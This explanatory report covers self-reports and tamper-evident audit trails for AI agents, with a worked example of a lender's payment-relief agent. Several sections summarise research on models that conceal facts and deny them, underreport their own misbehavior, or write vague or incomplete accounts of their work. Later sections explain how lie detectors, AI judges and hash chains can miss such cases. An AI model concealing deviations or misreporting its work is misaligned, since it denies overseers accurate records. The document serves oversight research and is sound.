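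### The agent noticed and did not say

To study concealment, researchers have to show that a model had a fact available when it denied it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found only limited evidence of a hidden belief in most of them. The models might instead have learned to give a fixed reply.

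They then built thirteen models of their own that state the hidden fact in their reasoning text. One of them treats every user as female, so it uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence about themselves into French. When a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its answer. A concealed deviation from Rule 1 would look much the same. The model would mention the unopened bank statement in its reasoning text but report no deviation in the trail.

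Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read these transcripts, including the reasoning, and judge whether the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, was 0.82. Guessing would score 0.5. Three other methods, which used the models' internal activity or the probabilities of their answers, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The same methods had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the underlying models told because a prompt instructed them to.

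Cooney and colleagues point out that the result for GPT-5.5 Pro is partly an artefact, because they kept only cases where the reasoning text showed clear signs of the belief. A deployer may not have that text. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained separate reasoning passages, and the median passage was 40 characters long.

Even without the reasoning, the lender can choose who judges the conversation and how to phrase the question. Hopkins and colleagues put models under pressure in 12 settings. In one, they threatened a chess model with shutdown if it played too well. They then compared asking models directly ("Did you lie?") with asking them to judge a transcript as an outsider. Models of every size did better as outsiders, which agrees with the earlier findings on Qwen3 and Claude models.

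The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the third person, though. The basic direct question came with definitions of lying and allowed only a one-letter answer. The outsider version had no definitions, but it let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100. The chance to reason in writing might account for some of the gain. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had little room to improve, since simple prompts already gave it an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

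Hopkins and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. A model playing a role may avoid breaking character when someone addresses it directly. Or a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer and so fail to notice it. In one setting, for example, models picked wrong answers marked with a star and then justified them from the content of the question. The part of the computation that produced the justification may never have received the information that the star affected the answer.

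Blandfort and Pawar found more direct signs that models are reluctant to report their own misbehavior. On evaluations where a high rate of the tested behavior is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. In a test of tool misuse under pressure, models consistently denied misuse when asked about themselves or any other named model, but their answers about agents in general varied with the situation. The models evidently had relevant knowledge that they did not apply to themselves, although Blandfort and Pawar can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

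Lie detectors work less well on types of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to recognise their own lies and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but it was only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. If the lender trains a checker on skipped documents, the checker may not recognise a misleading reason for a refusal.

### The report is too vague to use

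Self-reports can be too vague to show what the agent did. "Documentation reviewed with some flexibility" might be an admission that the agent didn't open the bank statement, but it could mean many other things. Ordinary closing reports also leave out most of the work. In the typical coding session, the agent took 59 actions and its report made four claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what the reports left out in two ways. One measure, *omission*, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report matched. A language model extracted the claims from each report, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, by file name or command where possible and with an AI judge otherwise. Omission averaged 90.6% over 5,115 sessions.

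To measure *recoverability*, the researchers gave a model only the report and told it to list the types of action the report implied, without adding likely guesses. They then compared this list with the log. The average F1 score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both figures depend heavily on the report's length, and neither measures how often its statements are false. A four-claim report on 59 actions can mention at most 4/59 (7%) of them, because each claim counts for only one action. If a reader correctly inferred one action from each claim, the F1 score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, even though every sentence was true. The omission measure also gives a deleted folder and an opened file the same weight.

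A reviewer would have no particular reason to expect more trouble in the sessions with the shortest reports. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, and recoverability was unrelated to how far the agent had departed from its plan.

About 63% of the claims described actions, 32% described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and only 5% stated that the agent had not done something. A report of compliance with Rule 3 would be a claim of this last kind. The researchers could support a claim such as "I did not modify the config" by finding no log entry that touched the file, but that method fails for Rule 3 once the agent has opened a file with health information. Some reports also gave precise numbers that the log didn't support, such as 39 modified files or 62 added tests, when the log showed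 only a handful of edits.

None of this shows how often reports miss deviations. The sessions had no policy to judge the agent against, and a report could omit 90% of the actions and still disclose every deviation. All the data came from coding agents, 83% of it from one product, Claude Code. The researchers looked for comparable material from other fields, but one of the two collections they considered contained no text written by the agents.

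### The deviation never happened

An outsider reading an incomplete transcript can report a deviation that never happened. Suppose the agent opened both documents, but a software fault dropped the line recording one of them from the log. A fresh session that reads the log may then report a deviation from Rule 1.

Models also sometimes underrate themselves. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, but its estimates of its accuracy in each subject were on average 68 percentage points too low. An agent that underrates itself this much could fill an audit trail with reports of deviations it didn't commit.

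Research figures don't always show how many reports would be false. Cooney and colleagues obtained a balanced accuracy of 0.82 with GPT-5.5 Pro. A system could get that score by catching 64% of deviations with no false alarms, or by correctly classifying 82% of deviations and 82% of non-deviations. At the lender, the second case would mean 1,640 deviations caught and 17,640 false reports, so fewer than one report in eleven would be correct.

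A small error in setting the threshold can also have a large effect. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a published detector reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. They found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and after they corrected it, the detector caught 73.2%. On the lender's figures, the corrected detector would catch 1,464 deviations instead of 1,920, with the same 980 false reports.

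### AI judges can be too lenient

Using another AI model to decide whether a self-report was wrong costs little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their AI judge on 99 claims. A human coder, who did not see the judge's verdicts, decided whether the log supported each claim.

| | AI judge: supported | AI judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Human coder: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Human coder: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

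They agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. But two raters who accept different shares of claims will agree on some by chance. Here the human coder accepted 36% and the judge 67%, so the expected chance agreement is 0.36 × 0.67 + 0.64 × 0.33, or about 0.45. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The judge also erred mostly by accepting claims it should have rejected. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected. A lender that used such a judge to search for bad self-reports would miss more than half of them.

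The judge had classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. Because the judge was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. Leniency is less of a problem for their omission figure, because a lenient judge would match too many actions and make the reports look more complete than they were. The human verdicts are also open to dispute, since 77% of the verdicts in an earlier round with three options were "partial".

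Other judges have done better on other material. In the lie-detection study by Hopkins and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on none of the examples in which a model had given in to a user's mistaken view. Each type had ten examples or fewer, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a judge that works for one rule may fail on another.

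Using several AI judges may not solve the problem. Contreras compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings by people and by a panel of three AI judges. For responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated with the AI ratings at 0.53 and with the human ratings at 0.18. The difference is suggestive at best, because it was barely significant (p = 0.042) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons. If it is real, AI judges may share a bias with the models they assess, and agreement among the judges would not reveal it. The lender would then need people to read some of the entries its AI judge had approved, especially under Rule 4, where the log gives the judge little evidence.

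## What should each record contain?

Reviewers may check the lender's entries months after the decision, when the agent's session no longer exists and the lender may have changed the prompt or the policy. Because they can't ask the agent what it meant, each record has to contain the self-report and enough context for someone unfamiliar with the case to test it.

### A complete record

The table shows a full record, with fictitious identifiers, for the €2,400 request, on which the agent broke Rule 1. The model writes only the verdicts on the four rules. Software fills in the rest of the original entry because it has the exact times and versions, which the model would have to recall or guess.

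| Part | Content | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Entry SR-412 on request PR-300. Decision written on 12 March 2026 at 10:14:07 UTC, letter sent at 10:14:09, report made at 10:14:21 | Software |
| Versions | Agent release 3.1, model release of 3 February 2026, prompt template 7, document reader 2.4 | Software |
| Policy | Payment-relief policy, version 2 | Software |
| Inputs and actions | Form F1, payslip D1 and bank statement D2 in the document store; event log, lines 1 to 4 | Software |
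| Request for the report | Question template 5, same session, with the four rules printed in full: "For each rule, state whether you complied, deviated, are uncertain, or the rule did not apply. Name the log line or document that shows this." | Software |
| Rule 1 | Deviated. Checked income against D1 only and did not open D2. Evidence: log line 2 | Model |
| Rule 2 | Not applicable. The total amount is €2,400. Evidence: F1 | Model |
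| Rule 3 | Complied. F1 and D1 contain no health information. Evidence: F1, D1 | Model |
| Rule 4 | Not applicable. The request was not refused. Evidence: log line 3 | Model |
| Provisional severity | Low, based on the rule and the amount | Software |
| Review, added on 13 March | Reviewer 17 read D1, D2 and the document store's access list, which shows that the store served only D1. Deviation confirmed. D2 supports the stated income, so the approval stands. Severity low. Prompt change requested in ticket 88 | Person |

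### What each part is for

The entry number and the request number show which decision the report concerns. They are separate because one request can have several reports, such as one from the agent and another from a fresh session that read the log. The times show that this report came after the letter had gone out, too late to stop it.

Recording versions lets the risk team link a change in behaviour to a new prompt, a new model release or an update to the document reader. Ojewale and colleagues would also record the settings for text generation, retrieval and guardrails, in enough detail to explain the system's behaviour but without every low-level setting. They also point out that a provider may patch or retrain a model after deployment. The lender should therefore record the most specific release identifier the provider offers.

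The policy version determines what counts as a deviation. Suppose version 3 lets the agent rely on one document for amounts under €3,000. The payslip request would comply with version 3 but deviated from version 2, which applied on 12 March. A reader who had only the current policy would think the agent's correct report of a deviation was false.

For inputs and actions, the record points to the documents and the event log instead of copying them. A copy could differ from the original, and a summary by the model could contain the errors the log is supposed to expose. The pointers must lead to the files as they were at the time, since a borrower may later replace a payslip. Even then, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* notes, a record captures the data the system received, not the data it should have received. If the store had returned last year's payslip, the record would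 accurately show the agent checking the wrong figure.

Each rule has its own verdict, so that admitting a violation of one rule can't hide a failure to report on another. The "uncertain" verdict gives the model an alternative to guessing. If the payslip had shown sick pay, for example, the agent might have been unable to determine whether counting it as income meant using health information. The lender should still track how often this verdict appears, because a model could use it to avoid admitting violations.

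The "not applicable" label matters mostly for calculating the violation rate. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests exceeded €10,000 and the agent wrongly decided 100 of those itself, it would have broken Rule 2 in 10% of the cases the rule covers. If the lender counted every small request as compliant, the calculated rate would be 0.1%.

The pointers to evidence let software do part of the checking. For example, a program can reject an entry that cites line 9 of a four-line log. Confirming that the agent did *not* open a file is harder, because the evidence is the absence of a line in the log. So the reviewer in the example also used the document store's access list, which a separate system had written.

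The team uses severity to decide what to review first. It needs its own field because a deviation with a low rating should still count as a deviation. The lender's software sets a provisional level from a fixed scale, and the reviewer can change it. Leaving this to the model would be risky because an agent can admit a deviation and still misjudge the damage, as Replit's did.

The lender needs to record the exact wording of the request for the report because wording affects how much models admit. Li and colleagues, for example, got models to disclose more by asking multiple-choice questions first. If admissions rise in May, the team should check for a rewritten question before concluding that the agent has got worse. The entry also shows whether the question was asked in the original session or a fresh one, because that affects how much models admit too.

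The record of the review shows whether anyone acted on the report. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording when someone detected a problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up resulted. The evidence is easy to leave out. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* warns that a record of human intervention can't by itself distinguish real judgement from a formality. "Deviation confirmed" might mean only that someone pressed a button, but a list of the files the reviewer opened, ideally taken from the document store, is some evidence that they examined the case.

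### A vague entry for the same request

The agent might instead have written: "Income verified. Minor procedural variation with no impact on the outcome. Policy otherwise followed."

A reviewer can't tell which rule this self-report concerns. The reviewer also can't call "Income verified" false, because it is true if one payslip is enough. The claim of no impact has no basis, since the agent never opened the document that might have contradicted the payslip. To find out what happened, the reviewer has to reconstruct the case from the log, as if there were no self-report.

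Vague entries also make the statistics unreliable. One reviewer might count this entry as an admission and another might count it as clean. If all 1,600 of the lender's correct admissions looked like this, its recall could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the reviewer. Reviewers could use the access list to disprove a specific entry such as "Did not open D2".

### Clean entries, corrections and timing

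Of the lender's 100,000 entries, 97,420 record no deviation. Deleting them would save very little storage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format for AI agents, estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. At 2,000 bytes each, a year of clean entries would take up less than 200 megabytes. Long explanations would add to that, but probably not enough to matter.

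The 400 missed deviations are all among those clean entries. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes the same pattern in fraud detection, where a payment the system flags usually generates a review or a case file, but a fraud it misses leaves no further record. Without the clean entries, the lender couldn't sample for possible misses. It also couldn't tell a request with no reported deviation from one where the software never asked the question or lost the answer.

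A reviewer who finds that a clean entry is wrong should add a correction with its own number, time, author and reason, pointing to the original, and leave the original unchanged. Otherwise the lender destroys its evidence of how reliable the reports are. If it overwrote all 400 wrong clean entries and all 980 false reports, the trail would show 2,000 deviations, all correctly reported. The agent's recall and precision would both appear to be 100%, when they were 80% and 62%. The original is also needed because the correction may itself be wrong, for instance if the reviewer relied on a log with a missing line.

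The record should also distinguish a report made during the task from one made afterwards. If, before writing the decision, the agent reports that it has opened only one document, the lender's software can still send it back for the other. A report after the task can cover all the work, but the borrower may already have the letter. Asking before the decision may also remind the agent of Rule 1 and prevent the deviation, so the lender shouldn't compare deviation rates between requests where the question came early and those where it came late. A report from a fresh session weeks later is a third kind, because that session has only the stored record to go on.

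Sharif's format has a mandatory field that shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires a record of the authorisation before any action that changes an outside system, and a second record of the result. This is because a record written afterwards can document an action but can't prove that any check took place beforehand. The lender would need a similar label on self-reports, showing when the AI made each one relative to the decision as well as to the writing of the record.

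### What two existing formats include

The framework from Ojewale and colleagues covers a model's lifecycle from training data through selection, adaptation and deployment to daily operation. Every event record includes an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form details field, and fields that make later changes detectable. Sectors can add their own requirements in "profiles". A high-risk profile might require an approval before every deployment.

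The framework is strongest on the human decisions around a model. A waiver, for example, records who permitted a departure from a standard control, why, and for how long. If the lender's head of risk had allowed single-document checks for one week while the document store was faulty, a reviewer would need that waiver to judge the payslip request.

It has less detail on individual decisions. For each request to a deployed model, the accompanying software library records the type of request, the response time, a hash of the content (a short code computed from it) and optionally a brief preview. The core has no field for a policy or for the model's assessment of its own compliance. An attestation can state that a deployment complies with a policy, but a person writes it. The lender could put self-reports in the details field or define a profile for them.

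Each record in Sharif's format covers a single action. The format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI is the only author, and the draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard. The "Standards Track" label on its cover is the status the author hopes it will reach. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027 unless something replaces it sooner. Under the draft's own notice, it may be cited only as "work in progress".

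The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the action's type and outcome, and identifiers for the record, agent and session. The model's identifier and a reference to the policy behind a decision are optional. None of the seven action types is a self-report. An agent can give a risk score for an action and its confidence in a decision, but neither shows whether the agent followed a rule.

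The outcome field could mislead a reader. "Success" means that the action finished as intended, so every step of the payslip request would count as a success. For a tool call, the format requires only the tool's name and a hash of its parameters. If the lender's tool is called "open document", a reader can't see directly which document the agent opened, and Rule 1 could become undecidable again. To find out, the lender would have to keep the parameters elsewhere or hash the possible files and compare the results with the recorded hash.

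Sharif allows an agent with weak or no proof of identity to keep its own log if it declares this. For agents with stronger proof, a separate component should write the log, because an agent could omit or alter its own records. A self-report has to come from the model, but the lender can still have a separate component ask the question and store the answer word for word, so that the agent cannot revise it.

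### Decisions spread over several agents

Suppose the lender's coordinating agent passes the income check to a second agent, which opens only the payslip and replies "income verified". The coordinator approves the request and reports that it followed Rule 1, and it may have no information suggesting otherwise.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* proposes recording a decision that involves several agents as a graph of delegated tasks. Each agent would record the task it received, the policy it consulted, the constraints it checked, any work it delegated and its output. Shared identifiers would link each agent's record to those of the agents above and below it in the graph. The trail would also record what each agent was authorized to do and which part of the result it produced.

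In the lender's case, the wording of the delegated task is especially useful. If the coordinator wrote "check the income against two documents", the second agent didn't follow the instruction. If it wrote only "check the income", the coordinator didn't pass on the rule, and its prompt should be fixed. The verdict on Rule 1 should come from the agent that opened the documents. A cautious way to combine verdicts is to mark the whole decision as a deviation if any agent deviated, and as uncertain if none did but at least one was unsure.

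This proposal comes closer to self-reporting than the other two, since agents would give their reasons and their own estimates of confidence. However, it doesn't include a verdict on each rule. According to the proposal, a model may also cite constraints that had no effect on its output, so the agent's statements would be tied to fixed checks in the surrounding software. For Rule 1, the check could be a gate that accepts a decision only after the agent has opened two documents. The gate would also prevent most deviations from the rule, so the lender should probably build it whether or not it collects self-reports.

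The proposal, an analysis that nobody has yet implemented or tested, divides the evidence about a decision into six groups: context, logic, boundaries such as thresholds, indicators of quality, overrides, and time. Systems of several language-model agents don't produce any of these in full without extra instrumentation. With the proposed additions, four would be partly available, but only if every agent supplies its records, which an outside company's model reached through a commercial interface may not do.

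Sharif's format handles this more simply, with a delegation record that names the receiving agent and any limits on it. Parallel work gets its own linked session. The format specifies only a hash of the task description, though, so the lender would have to store the wording elsewhere to find out where the rule was lost.

| | Ojewale and colleagues | Sharif | *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* |
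|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Versioned safety policies, but no core field | Optional reference | Policy that each agent consulted |
| **Model's own assessment** | None | Optional risk score and confidence | Reasons and quality estimates |
| **Verdict on each rule** | None | None | None |
| **Human decisions** | Approvals, waivers, attestations, incident handling | Overrides and escalations | Overrides and escalations |
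| **Stage** | Small open-source library | Individual draft | Analysis only |

### ISO/IEC 24970

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a joint standard on logging in AI systems. National members voted on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026. On 5 June 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the text had just reached the final-draft stage. The project page of Germany's standards body (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*) now uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" and still marks the European version as a final draft. This suggests that the international text is finished or nearly so, but it doesn't establish that ISO has published it. The European version may take longer, since an earlier ISO/IEC catalogue entry listed it for June 2027.

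According to ISO/IEC, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. The German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the 2025 draft, lists three occasions for logging: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The logs must include details of errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, and its sample data structure is only guidance.

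A log of the payslip request would contain little under the error headings, because the software worked as designed. The log could still cover the request itself, since the contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) includes user requests and their results among the operational triggers. Under automated monitoring, the list includes attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain and model drift. Neither this list nor VDE's summary mentions a model's assessment of its own compliance. A lender could perhaps treat self-reports as a form of monitoring, but it would have to design the fields itself.

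Sharif's draft is not a good guide to ISO/IEC 24970. It describes the standard as covering the life cycle processes of AI systems, but ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), covers those.

### Full records and privacy

Full records help reviewers but expose borrowers' data. Self-reports create a further problem under Rule 3, because an agent can disclose health information while reporting that it didn't use it. For example, if the agent writes "I did not use the note about the hospital stay", it has put health information into the audit trail.

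Sharif proposes keeping raw inputs and outputs out of the trail and storing only their hashes. Reviewers can later use a hash to confirm that a document is unchanged, but they can't read a self-report from its hash. Hashes also protect short, predictable content poorly. If a field can only be "sick pay" or "no sick pay", anyone can compute both hashes and see which one matches. Sharif recognises part of this problem, telling organisations in the draft to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form".

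A workable compromise is to split the record into two layers, which Sharif and Ojewale et al. both allow. The first would contain the request number, times, versions, the four verdicts without their explanations, the severity and the review result. The second, under stricter access controls, would hold the borrower's documents, the full prompts and the model's explanations. Analysts would see only the first layer. A reviewer could open the second for one request at a time after giving a reason, and the software would log the access.

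*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists checks that fit this arrangement. An assessor would ask whether the organisation collects only data it needs for a defined purpose, replaces names with pseudonyms, grants access by role, and has rules for keeping and deleting records. The first layer would still not be anonymous, because the lender can look up who made request PR-300.

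The lender could delete the second layer sooner than the first, within whatever periods the law sets. After that, nobody can recheck the verdicts on Rules 3 and 4, so reviews and sampling have to happen before the deletion. The lender would have to keep the second layer longer for disputed cases.

If a borrower successfully asks for erasure, Sharif's format replaces the record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the identifier, the time and the reason for deletion but not the content, so the lender can still account for the missing entry. The lender must exclude tombstones from its compliance figures, however, because the format gives each one the outcome "success", even if the original action failed.

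## How can a reader tell that the trail is unaltered and complete?

A tombstone shows that the lender deleted a record. But someone could also delete a record without leaving a tombstone, or change the payslip entry from "Rule 1 deviated" to "Rule 1 complied" the week before an audit. Well-understood techniques that take few resources can expose changes like these. They can't show that every decision has a record. Checking that requires a count of decisions from outside the trail.

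### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A reader who kept an entry's hash can therefore compute the hash again later and compare the two to see whether the entry has changed.

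This works only if the software writes the entry in exactly the same form each time. JSON, a common text format for records, lets two programs write the same fields in different orders, which changes the hash even though the content is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore used a stricter binary format for its agent log.

Separate hashes would not reveal that someone had removed an entry along with its hash. A *hash chain* links the entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next one:

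h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the record at position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the lender's chain has three records, and someone changes the middle one to "Rule 1 complied". The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
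|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | PR-299: no deviation | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| r_2 | PR-300: Rule 1 deviated | a90b | e417 |
| r_3 | PR-301: no deviation | 52fd | 0b66 |

A reader who recomputes the second hash gets e417, but the trail contains a90b. If the person who changed the record also replaced a90b with e417, the mismatch moves to the third record, because H(e417 ‖ r_3) is 0b66 and the trail contains 52fd. To remove every mismatch, that person would have to replace every hash from the changed record to the end of the chain.

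The newest record is the easiest to change because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed the changes at every position except the end of the log.

### Why someone outside must hold a copy of the hash

An operator who controls the whole chain can recompute it. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built takes about 48 millionths of a second per event. At that speed, the lender could rebuild a year's chain of 100,000 self-reports in about five seconds, and the result would pass every check that the original passed. Cutting off the newest records is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A reader therefore can't tell from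 the chain alone whether records have been removed from the end.

One defence is to mix a secret key into each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-record logs with five kinds of tampering, including deletion, reordering and a forged first record whose hash the attacker also copied into the second. The check detected all 500 attempts, but the attacker didn't have the key. The lender does, so a keyed chain protects against an intruder or a junior employee but not against the lender.

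A digital signature has the same limit. Only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges in *NovaFabric* that whoever holds his recording system's private key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

The lender can give up this power by sending its latest hash each night to someone it does not control. A timestamping service, for example, signs the hash together with the time and returns the result. The 32-byte hash contains no readable borrower data. If the outside copy from 12 March is 52fd and someone rewrites the PR-300 entry in June, the rebuilt chain gives 0b66 at that point, and an auditor who compares the two will see the difference. The timestamp shows that the records existed by that night, but not exactly when the agent made each decision.

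Records newer than the last outside copy remain unprotected. *CATP* (2026) demonstrated this with a chain of 600 records and outside copies of the hash at records 200 and 400. When the chain was cut to 350 records, the auditor could no longer reproduce the hash for record 400 and so detected the cut. A cut to 550 records passed every check. The lender makes about 274 decisions a day, so with nightly copies, roughly that many records are open to change at any time. The number grows if the service is down or the lender deliberately delays sending the hash. Someone outside the lender should therefore check that the hash arrives each night and ask why if it doesn't.

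An outside copy also stops the lender from keeping two histories, one for the auditor and one for the regulator, each of which could be a valid chain. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checks on a single log detected none of ten such forks, while comparison with published hashes detected all ten. This works only if the auditor and the regulator use the same published hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They say this makes sense mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. The lender already knows who its auditor and regulator are, so a timestamping service would probably be enough.

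### Merkle trees

With a chain, an auditor who wants to check only the PR-300 entry against an outside hash must recompute every link between the two, and so needs all the records in between. If the lender published one hash a year, the auditor could need tens of thousands of other borrowers' records.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four records, and a_i for the hash of record r_i:

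root = H( H(a_1 ‖ a_2) ‖ H(a_3 ‖ a_4) )

To prove that r_3 belongs to the tree, the lender gives the auditor r_3 and two hashes, a_4 and H(a_1 ‖ a_2). The auditor hashes r_3, joins the result to a_4, hashes again, joins that to the other hash, and hashes once more. If the result equals the root that an outsider holds, r_3 was in the tree when the lender published the root. The auditor can check this without seeing any other record.

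In a Merkle tree of four records, proving that one of them is in the trail takes two hashes, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. Since 100,000 is between 2^16 (65,536) and 2^17 (131,072), a proof for one of 100,000 records takes at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes and 448 bytes at 10,000 records, as expected. Zhang had to abandon a test at 100,000 records because the program reloaded all the stored hashes every time it added a record. Merkle trees don't require this reloading, but a deployer should test for it before relying on a similar tool.

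As in Sharif's format, the chain or tree can contain hashes of the content instead of the content itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content under its own key and store it separately. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. If the lender has to erase a borrower's data, it can destroy the keys to that data and leave the chain intact. Their design derives each event's key from a key shared by the batch, so the lender would also have to destroy or replace the shared key. They leave open whether data protection law would accept this as erasure.

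### What it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured each layer of their prototype on artificial workloads. Plain logging took a median of 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 272 bytes per event. Adding the hash chain, Merkle tree and preparation for publishing raised this to 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch and signing its root. Five real runs of a coding agent showed the same pattern, although they contained only 38 events in total.

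If the lender records four log lines and a self-report for each request, it has 500,000 events a year. On these figures, those events would need 24 seconds of computing time and 256 megabytes of storage. Publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much work the networks charge for but assumed the prices, so the dollar amounts are only a guide. At those prices, publishing one hash a night on the cheap network would cost the lender less than a dollar a year.

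Cost, then, doesn't explain why tamper-evident records are so rare. *Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, while the other three kept just an append-only log written by the framework itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and likewise found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

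Tools with the right mathematics may still lack an outside party to hold the hashes. The released version of *CATP* prepares hashes for publication but doesn't publish them on a schedule, and *BioFirewall* can connect to an outside store but doesn't operate one. A lender that buys "tamper-evident logging" should ask who receives the hashes and confirm with the recipient that they arrive.

### An intact chain can have gaps

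*Hearsay* also tested whether a hash chain reveals a record that was wrong from the start. The researchers modified a coding tool so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the tool wrote them.

Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used framework that the researchers ran as released, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, or sends one with an invalid argument, the framework rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and nothing in the finished records indicated a gap.

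Zhao proves that better protection of the same records can't solve this problem. Two hypothetical versions of the lender's year show why. In one, the agent made 98,500 decisions and the software recorded a self-report for each. In the other, it made 100,000 and the software lost 1,500 self-reports. The surviving records could be identical in both versions, down to the hashes, signatures and timestamps, so a rule that examines only those records must give the same verdict both times. Either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of the versions, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

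A reader can look for missing entries by comparing the trail with a record that neither the agent nor its operators write. In Zhao's teaching example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The comparison doesn't explain the difference. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

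### Measuring capture coverage

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, turns this comparison into a number, *capture coverage*:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of records that should exist under a rule set in advance, such as "one self-report for every decision". M is the number of those records that exist and pass validation. Multiple records of the same decision count once, so duplicates can't make up for missing records.

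N_expected has to come from a source outside the trail. If the lender has 98,500 self-reports and uses that as the number of decisions, C is 98,500 / 98,500, or 1, however many self-reports are missing. The payment system is a better source because it has to change the instalment plan for every approval, whether or not the agent's software logged anything. It won't contain refusals, because they don't change the instalments, but the lender could count the refusal letters in its mail system.

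Suppose the two systems together show 100,000 decisions:

C = 98,500 / 100,000 = 0.985

If 98.5% of a year's 100,000 decisions have a self-report, 1,500 do not. If the losses were random, about 2% of the missing records, or 30, would concern deviations. At worst, all 1,500 would, out of the year's 2,000 deviations. A reader of the trail could then find at most 500 deviations in 98,500 records, a rate of about 0.5% instead of 2%. If fewer than 1,500 deviations were serious, every serious case could be missing.

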